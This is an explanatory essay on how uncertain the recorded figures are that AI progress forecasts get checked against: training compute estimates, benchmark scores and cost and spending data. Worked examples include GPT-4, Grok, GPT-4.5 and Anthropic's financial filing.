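# Uncertain ground truth in the data used to check AI progress models

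## What are AI progress models checked against?

An AI progress model is a quantitative model that predicts how AI will develop. Some of these models predict inputs, such as the computing power or money used to train a system. Others predict capabilities, such as the score that systems will reach on a test or the date of a milestone. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The review found that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against, and little independent validation of its influential models. It recommends that researchers systematically compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

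That advice works only if somebody has recorded the outcomes. Forecasters can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer reading that is accurate to within a fraction of a degree. Few measurements of AI progress are that precise, and many of the figures that analysts treat as outcomes are estimates, some of them rough.

### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known compute-based model is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It uses estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and trends in the computing resources available to developers to project when those resources will match the brain. The result is a range of dates with a median around 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to the biological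 inputs can move the date by decades.

A trend extrapolation needs no theory of what drives progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the release date and time horizon of each leading AI system. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over time and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. Extending the trend, they estimated that the horizon would reach a month of working hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

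Nobody can check either date yet, but some forecasts have nearer or simpler targets. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 released models, with a median of 165, will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) by the end of 2028. To check this forecast, someone will have to decide which models exceeded the threshold, and the developers of many models will not have disclosed the figure.

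### A backtest in three steps

In a backtest, an analyst uses a model to predict values for a past period, then scores the predictions by how far they are from the recorded values.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a backtest of this kind on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. For each group after the first, they fitted their forecasting method only to the groups older than it, then predicted its scores. They compared the predictions with observed scores on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) from a public leaderboard. They measured the error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and observed scores.

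Pimpale and colleagues used this procedure to test six methods on frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The best method used a model's release date to predict a single summary of its performance across benchmarks, then used that summary to predict its score on the target benchmark. Its RMSE was 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. A similar method, which replaced the summary with ratings from human votes, came second at 0.095. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an RMSE of 0.119. The top two methods differ by little more than one percentage point, and the researchers warn that the small number of frontier models makes these errors noisy.

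The RMSE calculation assumes that the leaderboard scores are correct. If a recorded score is wrong, the RMSE includes that mistake along with the method's own error, and the calculation can't separate them. The same is true when someone publishes a forecast in advance and scores it when the date arrives.

### Four kinds of observed value

Sometimes the developer discloses a model's training compute. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model. A disclosed figure is usually the best an outsider can get, but it may itself be an estimate. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. It adds that its count of about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour) is too low because it leaves out failures,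 downtime and the loading of weights. *EngGPT2* (2026) explains its calculation more fully. It multiplies the average processing speed in each phase of training by the GPU hours, then adds up the phases to get 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-model releases and found that only two met their full criterion for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. The criterion is strict, and some of the other reports gave GPU hours or a compute budget but failed because they gave too little detail on method.

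When a developer discloses only some details of a model's training, outsiders estimate the rest. OpenAI wrote that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, converts this into FLOP by assuming a number format in which the chip peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation (the share of that peak achieved) of 30%. The result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, it would be 1.35 × 10^22. Other estimates rest on much less information. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to use secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

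A third kind of observed value is a test result, such as a benchmark score or the time horizon of about 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for OpenAI's o3. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a benchmark result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together at a given time, with some error. Changing the protocol can change the score even if the model stays the same. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. The best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%, so an analyst who looks up the model's score has to choose between the two results.

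Finally, some observed values are inferred from other estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability figure per model. No test measures that figure directly, and it is less reliable for models from 2019 to 2023, when fewer models and fewer overlapping results were available. Compute values can also be inferred from capability. When Epoch AI has almost no information about a model's hardware or data, it may estimate the model's compute from the amount other models needed to reach the same benchmark scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. Including them would be circular, because a progress model that predicts scores from compute would partly be checked against values derived from the same type of curve.

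Each kind of data covers only some models. Epoch AI lists training compute for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. Data is often missing where forecasters most want it. Among the 62 systems that Costa selected, compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) but were missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. Time horizons from METR, the organisation behind the work of Kwa and colleagues, existed only for closed models. Only seven systems had both, so a model that predicts time horizons from compute could be backtested on just seven points in this sample. Because Costa selected the systems, the percentages in his sample do not generalise to AI as a whole.

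### Errors as factors

Measurement error is the difference between the observed value and the true one. For quantities like compute it makes most sense on a logarithmic scale:

log10(observed value) = log10(true value) + error

The iGPT-L estimate, for example, multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation, so an error in any of the three multiplies the result. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Assuming 50% utilisation when the true figure was 30% makes the estimate 1.67 times too high, which adds 0.22 on the log10 scale, whatever the model's size. If the chip time was also wrong, the two errors add.

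The log scale also treats proportionally equal errors equally. An estimate three times too high lies 0.48 above the truth, and one three times too low lies 0.48 below it. On an ordinary scale, the overestimate's error would be three times as large. Steady exponential growth also becomes a straight line on the log scale, which is why Kwa and colleagues could fit one to time horizons. Benchmark scores, by contrast, cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and analysts usually state errors in them in percentage points.

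### Random error and bias

Suppose that four models each took exactly 10^25 FLOP to train, which is 25.0 on the log scale. One analyst makes a separate, unrelated mistake on each and records 25.2, 24.7, 25.2 and 24.9. Single entries are off by as much as a factor of two, yet the average is 25.0. This is random error: it varies independently from case to case, and it averages out. (It rarely cancels exactly with only four cases, as it does here.)

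Another analyst assumes 50% utilisation for all four models, but all of them ran at 30%. All four entries and their average come out at about 25.2, which is about 1.7 times too high. This is bias, which is error that the cases share or that drifts over time.

Collecting more data reduces only random error. If independent errors have a typical size of 0.3, the average over 100 models will typically be off by 0.03, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of models. The shared error of 0.2 would still be 0.2 with a thousand models.

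Observed values usually contain both independent and shared errors. Kwa and colleagues found wide error bars on each system's time horizon, but the errors were highly correlated between systems, since a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every system's horizon. They therefore trust the growth rate more than any particular system's horizon. That reasoning works as long as the shared error stays the same size, because an error that grew from year to year would distort the growth rate too.

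### From an interval to a standard deviation

Sources tend to state uncertainty as an interval. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. To compare it with the gap in a backtest, analysts convert it to a standard deviation, the usual measure of the typical size of an error. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is half the interval's width divided by 1.645.

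Epoch AI sorts its records into three confidence classes, each with a 90% interval. On the log10 scale they convert as follows.

| Class | 90% interval | Half-width | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 0.48 | 0.29 | about 2 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 1.0 | 0.61 | about 4 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 1.5 | 0.91 | about 8 |

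The last two columns assume a bell curve on the log scale, but Epoch AI gives only the bounds. The classes are also coarse, since a fully reported figure and one that rests on a guess about utilisation can both count as Confident. The charts in Epoch AI's *AI Models* use a question mark to flag Speculative records, some of which rest on leaks or partial information about hardware. Intervals like these also don't show whether the errors are independent. If fifty Speculative records share one wrong assumption, averaging them will not remove the resulting error.

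The inputs to a progress model can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a compute-based model, uses an estimate of how much text a human judge must read to tell an AI's work from an expert's. An internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing half the interval's width on a log scale by 1.282, the factor for an 80% interval of a normal distribution, gives a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude.

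### Ground truth by degrees

Researchers call the values they check a model against the "ground truth", but in this field some of those values are much more certain than others. Llama 2-70B is among the best-documented recent models in the database, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute in two ways. Chip hours give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a count of operations based on the model's size and training data gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%, or 0.04 on a base-10 log scale. Epoch AI classes the figure for GPT-4 as Speculative, and it could be off by 1.5 on the same scale, a factor of about 30, in either direction.

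Values also differ in how well defined the true quantity is. A training run uses a definite number of operations, even if nobody outside the company ever learns it. Capability may not be a single number, and Costa allows that the quantity underlying a benchmark score may have several dimensions. Better record-keeping would reduce the error in compute estimates but would not settle what a capability score should measure.

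How much uncertainty in a record matters depends on what the analyst wants to decide. For example, one model might predict that a system took 10^25 FLOP to train and another might predict twice that, a difference of 0.3 on the log scale, while the database shows the higher figure. If the record is as firm as the one for Llama 2-70B, the lower prediction is wrong. If the record is Speculative, the difference is a third of one standard deviation, and the record gives almost no reason to prefer either model.

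Disputes over the shape of progress raise the same difficulty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and compares the curves by their squared errors. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, partly because it uses the same data the curves were fitted to, and looks to later data to show which kind of model forecasts better. Later data can show this only where the curves differ by more than the error in the observed values. Any backtest in this field therefore needs to establish how close a model can come to the data before the remaining gap is too small to show whether the model is right.

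## How accurately is the training compute of undisclosed models known?

How closely a progress model can match the training compute data depends mostly on what developers publish. If a developer gives a model's size and the amount of text used in training, outsiders can usually estimate the training compute to within a factor of three. If it gives neither, the estimate may be off by a factor of 30. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no compute figure for several prominent models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

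### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI counts operations when it can, because an estimate from hardware usually involves a guess about utilisation. The count starts with one pass of a token through the network. Each connection does one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about two operations per connection. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the connections and takes about twice as many operations again, making six in all. In most language models the number of connections is close to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), which gives the usual formula:

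training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Text that the model trains on twice counts twice. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters.

The formula is a good approximation for large models but less accurate for small ones. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Putting the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens into the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, 37% higher. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, because they hold parameters but need almost no arithmetic.

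The hardware method, which produced the iGPT-L estimate described earlier, uses a different product:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since it can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Developers don't always report the format. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but didn't say which format they used or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that these two omissions could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

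### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI may estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Newer models tend to need less compute for the same score, so for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

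Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and imputing their values from the rest. In one test it left out three Llama 3 models at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
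| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven imputed values were too high, and the imputed values were on average 1.4 times the known ones (0.16 higher on the log10 scale). Seven results are too few to establish a bias, but there is reason to expect one. The curve will overestimate a new model's compute if the model is more efficient than those used to fit the curve. Epoch AI declined to impute a value for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

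It also declined for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores partly reflect the computing they use when answering, so the usual relation between score and training compute may not hold. That rules the method out for many of the most advanced current models. The test also included only models from developers that publish details, whereas the method is meant for models from developers that don't. Adding more models of the same kind would not remove this limit.

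### What the confidence labels cover

Epoch AI rates training compute estimates as Confident (within a factor of 3), Likely (within a factor of 10) or Speculative (within a factor of 31), depending on how many assumptions they need. An estimate is still Confident if only utilisation has to be guessed, because the usual range of 30% to 50% is narrow. Further gaps in the information, as with MedBERT, can lower the rating to Likely. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time are usually Speculative.

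These labels are an imperfect basis for error bars in a backtest. Each one describes the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a record can have a poor label and a good compute figure. Epoch AI also labels the same model differently in different places. Its guide to estimation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" record, but its list of models above 10^25 FLOP calls the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision", which is one step better. The list does label o1 "Speculative".

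### GPT-4, calculated twice

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture. Patel and Wong (2023) described the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a July 2023 article for subscribers to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, using information they had gathered "from many sources". Summaries of the leaked details soon circulated online. They reported that the training run used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, and that the model had about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats.

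That is enough to use both methods. For the A100's peak speed, *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay that tried to anticipate the model, gives 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format. With the midpoints of the leaked ranges:

chips: 25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

operations: 6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The ends of the leaked ranges move the chip estimate only between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI records 2.1 × 10^25.

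Both sets of inputs come from the same leak, so the close agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were separate. If the leak was wrong about which run it described, both estimates would be wrong. The leaked utilisation figure of 32% to 36% may also depend on the operation count. Engineers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needed by the number the chips could have done at peak speed. If the leaked figure was calculated this way, the two methods had to agree. An analyst who ignored it and assumed 30% to 50% would get anything from 1.9 to 3.2 × 10^25 operations from the same chips.

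Epoch AI's Speculative label is therefore a reasonable description of the evidence, but its interval is probably too wide for GPT-4. If the estimate could be too high by a factor of 31, GPT-4 could have used less compute than Llama 2-70B, a much weaker model from the same year.

Other figures also rely on this estimate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses Epoch AI's values for GPT-4's compute and training time to calculate that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. If OpenAI used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the centre could do about half as many.

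### What counts as training compute

Two analysts who agree on the chips and tokens used to train a model can still record different compute totals, because they may differ on what to count. Epoch AI includes pretraining (the main phase, in which a language model learns from a large body of text) and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. It records finetuning (further training for a narrower purpose) in a separate column, and relies largely on developers' descriptions to tell where finetuning begins. It counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so a figure from a source that counts the pair as one must be doubled to match.

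Training compute counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, even though the 8-bit operation is less precise. But estimating compute from hardware still requires knowing the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for an Nvidia H800 in 16-bit training and 1.513 × 10^15 in 8-bit training, so choosing the wrong format changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

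Failed runs, small experiments and models that never reach the public don't count towards a released model's training compute. They make up most of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese company.

The definition of training compute matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimated that this phase used between 1% and 30% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's early reasoning models. Even at 30%, leaving it out lowers the log10 of total training compute by only 0.11, but the share was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions an estimate that developers could increase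 compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and a record that left it out would then show half the true total. An inconsistent definition would therefore produce a growing error that distorts the trend.

Reinforcement learning further complicates hardware estimates because the model spends much of the phase generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. If a developer splits its chip hours equally between the two phases and achieves 25% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, an outsider who assumes 25% for both will overestimate total compute by 43%.

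Nobody has settled how to treat synthetic data when counting training compute. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model trained on text written by a large model should include the compute used to train the large model.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI has made public statements about its training runs, but Epoch AI describes them as "often vague". Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and labels both estimates high-precision. Other evidence suggests a somewhat lower figure for Grok 3. *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes Musk as writing that pretraining took ten times the compute of Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2. The trade publication R&D World reported about 200 million GPU hours for Grok 3, which comes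 to between 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming H100 chips, a 16-bit format and 30% to 50% utilisation.

xAI would have needed 65% utilisation to reach Epoch AI's figure with those hours. It may have trained partly in a faster 8-bit format, the reported hours may be too low, or Musk may have rounded. The highest and lowest readings differ by a factor of 2.2, which is modest for this data but large for a figure that readers might take as firm.

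The estimate for Grok 4 has the same uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100 hours by starting from Grok 3 and assuming how much xAI had scaled up. It puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 9% above Grok 3. But Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI claimed to have used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. To work out how much this adds to the total, outsiders would need to know reinforcement learning's share of Grok 3's compute. If that share was about 1% and pretraining compute stayed the same, the claim fits Epoch's estimate. If it was 10%, Grok 4 would have used nearly twice as much compute as Grok 3.

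### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

Epoch AI's pages support quite different values for the training compute of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Its list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently imputed from benchmark scores. For an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It explained that it had more evidence about these quantities than about the total in FLOP.

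Converting those ranges at 16-bit speed and 30% to 50% utilisation gives between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of the ranges gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the value in the list, and even the lowest estimate is above the listed value. If the hardware evidence is right, imputation missed much of the compute, perhaps because GPT-4.5 performed less well for its compute than the models used to fit the curve. An analyst who backtests a compute forecast against GPT-4.5 would reach different conclusions depending on which page they took the figure from.

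In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This was a surprise because OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Another such step would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI had not published either total, so Epoch AI based its argument on the company's incentives. Epoch AI roughly estimated that new reinforcement learning methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had while its rivals were gaining on it, so Epoch AI thought the company scaled them up on a smaller model.

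The conclusion concerns only the final run, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 as a whole. It also ranks the two models by compute rather than giving a figure. That ranking, if correct, is enough to show that the hundredfold pattern failed, because even the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is below 10^27. A forecast of 10^26 would be much harder to judge.

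### Looking for later disclosures

The best test of an estimate would be to compare it with a figure the developer released later. Few such tests exist, and the closest substitutes are imprecise.

Epoch AI's imputed training compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 hour, which Epoch AI treats as typical, $30 million would buy 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million would buy 3.6 × 10^25. The remark is consistent with the estimate, but it is too imprecise to reveal anything other than a very large error. When Epoch AI worked from a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

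Inflection AI provided an indirect check on GPT-4's compute when it reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had disclosed for the previous version. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one. If so, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are close, but Inflection may have taken its figure for GPT-4 from the same leak as everyone else.

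MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed audited figures for their spending on research computing when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu hope for similar disclosures when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. These totals cover a whole company, and dividing them between models still takes guesswork. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the cost of the compute used to train MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 runs from $5 million to $51 million. OpenAI has also disclosed its total computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. That total limits how large a training run could have been but doesn't give the size of any particular run.

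### From a factor of two to no estimate

Researchers used to be more confident in compute data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled estimates for 123 milestone systems and expected most to be accurate "within a factor of about two". To account for this error when calculating confidence intervals for their trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17 on the log10 scale, compared with the 0.29 implied by Epoch AI's best class, Confident.

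The factor of two came from comparing two estimation methods on a few papers. This comparison shows how far the methods disagree, but it can't detect an error that both share, and it excludes any model without enough published detail to apply both. Sevilla and colleagues recognised that their dataset favoured academic publications, that closed commercial systems were harder to cover, and that companies might not be disclosing their largest models.

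Training compute estimates may still be accurate to within about a factor of two for models with a published size and token count, but the most capable closed models of 2026 may have no estimates at all. Costa's August 2026 audit found none for any closed release from that year in its sample. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models has a training compute column, but apparently no entry there for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these gaps may close, since Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff sometimes add a compute estimate well after they add the model.

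### Why the gaps bias a trend

Some developers withhold training compute figures as a matter of company policy. These developers tend to have particularly large budgets, and more records have gone missing this way over time. The gaps can therefore bias a trend fitted to the remaining records, whereas random gaps would only make it less precise.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 on the log10 scale, for five years. An analyst records the largest run in each of the first three years. Then the leading companies stop disclosing, so for the last two years the analyst uses the largest open model, which took a fifth of the compute. Relative to the first year, the recorded log values are 0, 0.7, 1.4, 1.4 and 2.1, while the true values rise steadily to 2.8. A straight line fitted to the recorded values has a slope of 0.49, or growth of about threefold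 a year, and adding more open models would make this wrong estimate look more certain.

Epoch AI's records may already be missing the largest training runs. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known run, and reported that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by then should have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Readers can't tell from the records whether growth slowed or developers didn't disclose the compute of larger models. Missing estimates also make it harder to identify frontier models, because Epoch AI's *Overview* defines them as models in the top ten by training compute at release, and a model without an estimate can't be ranked.

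Selective disclosure can also bias compute estimates upward, because companies have more reason to publicize an enormous training run than a modest one. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a factor of 56 over that period. The largest runs had not always produced the best models, so a dataset that included Grok 4 but not GPT-5 would exaggerate how much compute went into the best systems.

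Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that missing compute values make little difference to one of its forecasts. It reports 70 notable base models for 2023, 44 of which had compute values. Extrapolating the two series gives 155 and 140 models for 2030, a small gap compared with the range of 68 to 310 between its conservative and aggressive scenarios. This is a fair point about the number of models, but it doesn't show that the missing models used the same amount of compute as the recorded ones, which matters for forecasting how many models will exceed a high threshold.

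The forecast will be hard to check for the same reason. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If the database lists only ten then, the projection may have been too high, or about twenty others may have crossed the threshold without their developers disclosing enough information to confirm it.

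## How firm are the figures for cost, spending and revenue?

Figures for the cost of a single model can differ by a factor of two or more even when nobody has made a mistake, because people use "cost" for several quantities. The narrowest is the price of renting enough chips for the final training run. Amortised cost is the value the chips lose during that run, assuming the developer bought them. Development cost adds experiments, failed runs and salaries. Company-wide compute spending covers every model, as well as the chips used to serve customers.

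### What GPT-4 cost

At an event in April 2023, somebody asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He replied that it had cost more, without explaining which costs he was including. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated $78 million, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated $40 million.

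The AI Index used rental prices. Cottier and colleagues used the amortised cost of hardware plus the cost of energy, and they put the price of buying all the hardware at about $800 million. The choice of method matters even more for a company that designs its own chips, such as Google, because making a chip costs Google much less than a customer pays to rent one.

| Final training run | GPT-4 | Google's Gemini Ultra |
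|---|---|---|
| Rental price | $78 million | $191 million |
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |

Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 by the first measure and a quarter less by the second. If a cost forecast and the data used to backtest it define cost differently, the backtest could get the order of the two models wrong. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the difference between GPT-4's two figures, $40 million and $78 million, equals about nine months of growth.

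Rental estimates also depend on the assumed price. The leaked figures for GPT-4 (25,000 chips for about 95 days) come to 57 million chip hours. A total of $78 million implies a price of $1.37 an hour. At $2 an hour, the total would be $114 million, which would fit Altman's remark without counting salaries or experiments. Altman could also have meant a broader total that included staff, who made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

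### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024) multiplies 2.788 million H800 chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many readers nevertheless compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies.

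The $5.6 million rental price of DeepSeek-V3's final run is fairly compared with that of another final run, such as GPT-4's $78 million, which is still 14 times as high. The research behind DeepSeek-V3 must have cost considerably more than $5.6 million. If the final run took the same share of research computing as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing, before salaries. Those shares come from other companies and cover all their models, so this range shows only the likely scale.

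### Anthropic's spending, before and after it filed accounts

Analysts piece together a company's spending from whatever documents exist. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits' tax forms are public, so official figures exist for its first few years. For later years, most figures come from journalists who have seen investor documents. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* describes Epoch AI's database of such reports. A company must file accounts before it sells shares to the public, and analysts can then check the earlier figures against those accounts.

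Anthropic filed accounts in the autumn of 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure had grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The accounts support the third-quarter figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.9 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter. The 2023 figure is at least plausible, since Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for that year imply total costs of $592 million.

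Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending, which it based on press reports and called "somewhat speculative", can also be checked against the filing. The news site The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and expected $4.5 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, was the cost of running models for customers, which brought total compute spending to $6.8 billion. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a figure of $7.3 billion in the filing.

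Readers can check other early figures in the same way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected Anthropic's reported projections for the second quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gave third-quarter revenue from media reports a few days before Anthropic filed it.

| Anthropic, $ billion | Before filing | Filed | Filed ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.59 | 1.02 |
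| Compute, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 1.07 |
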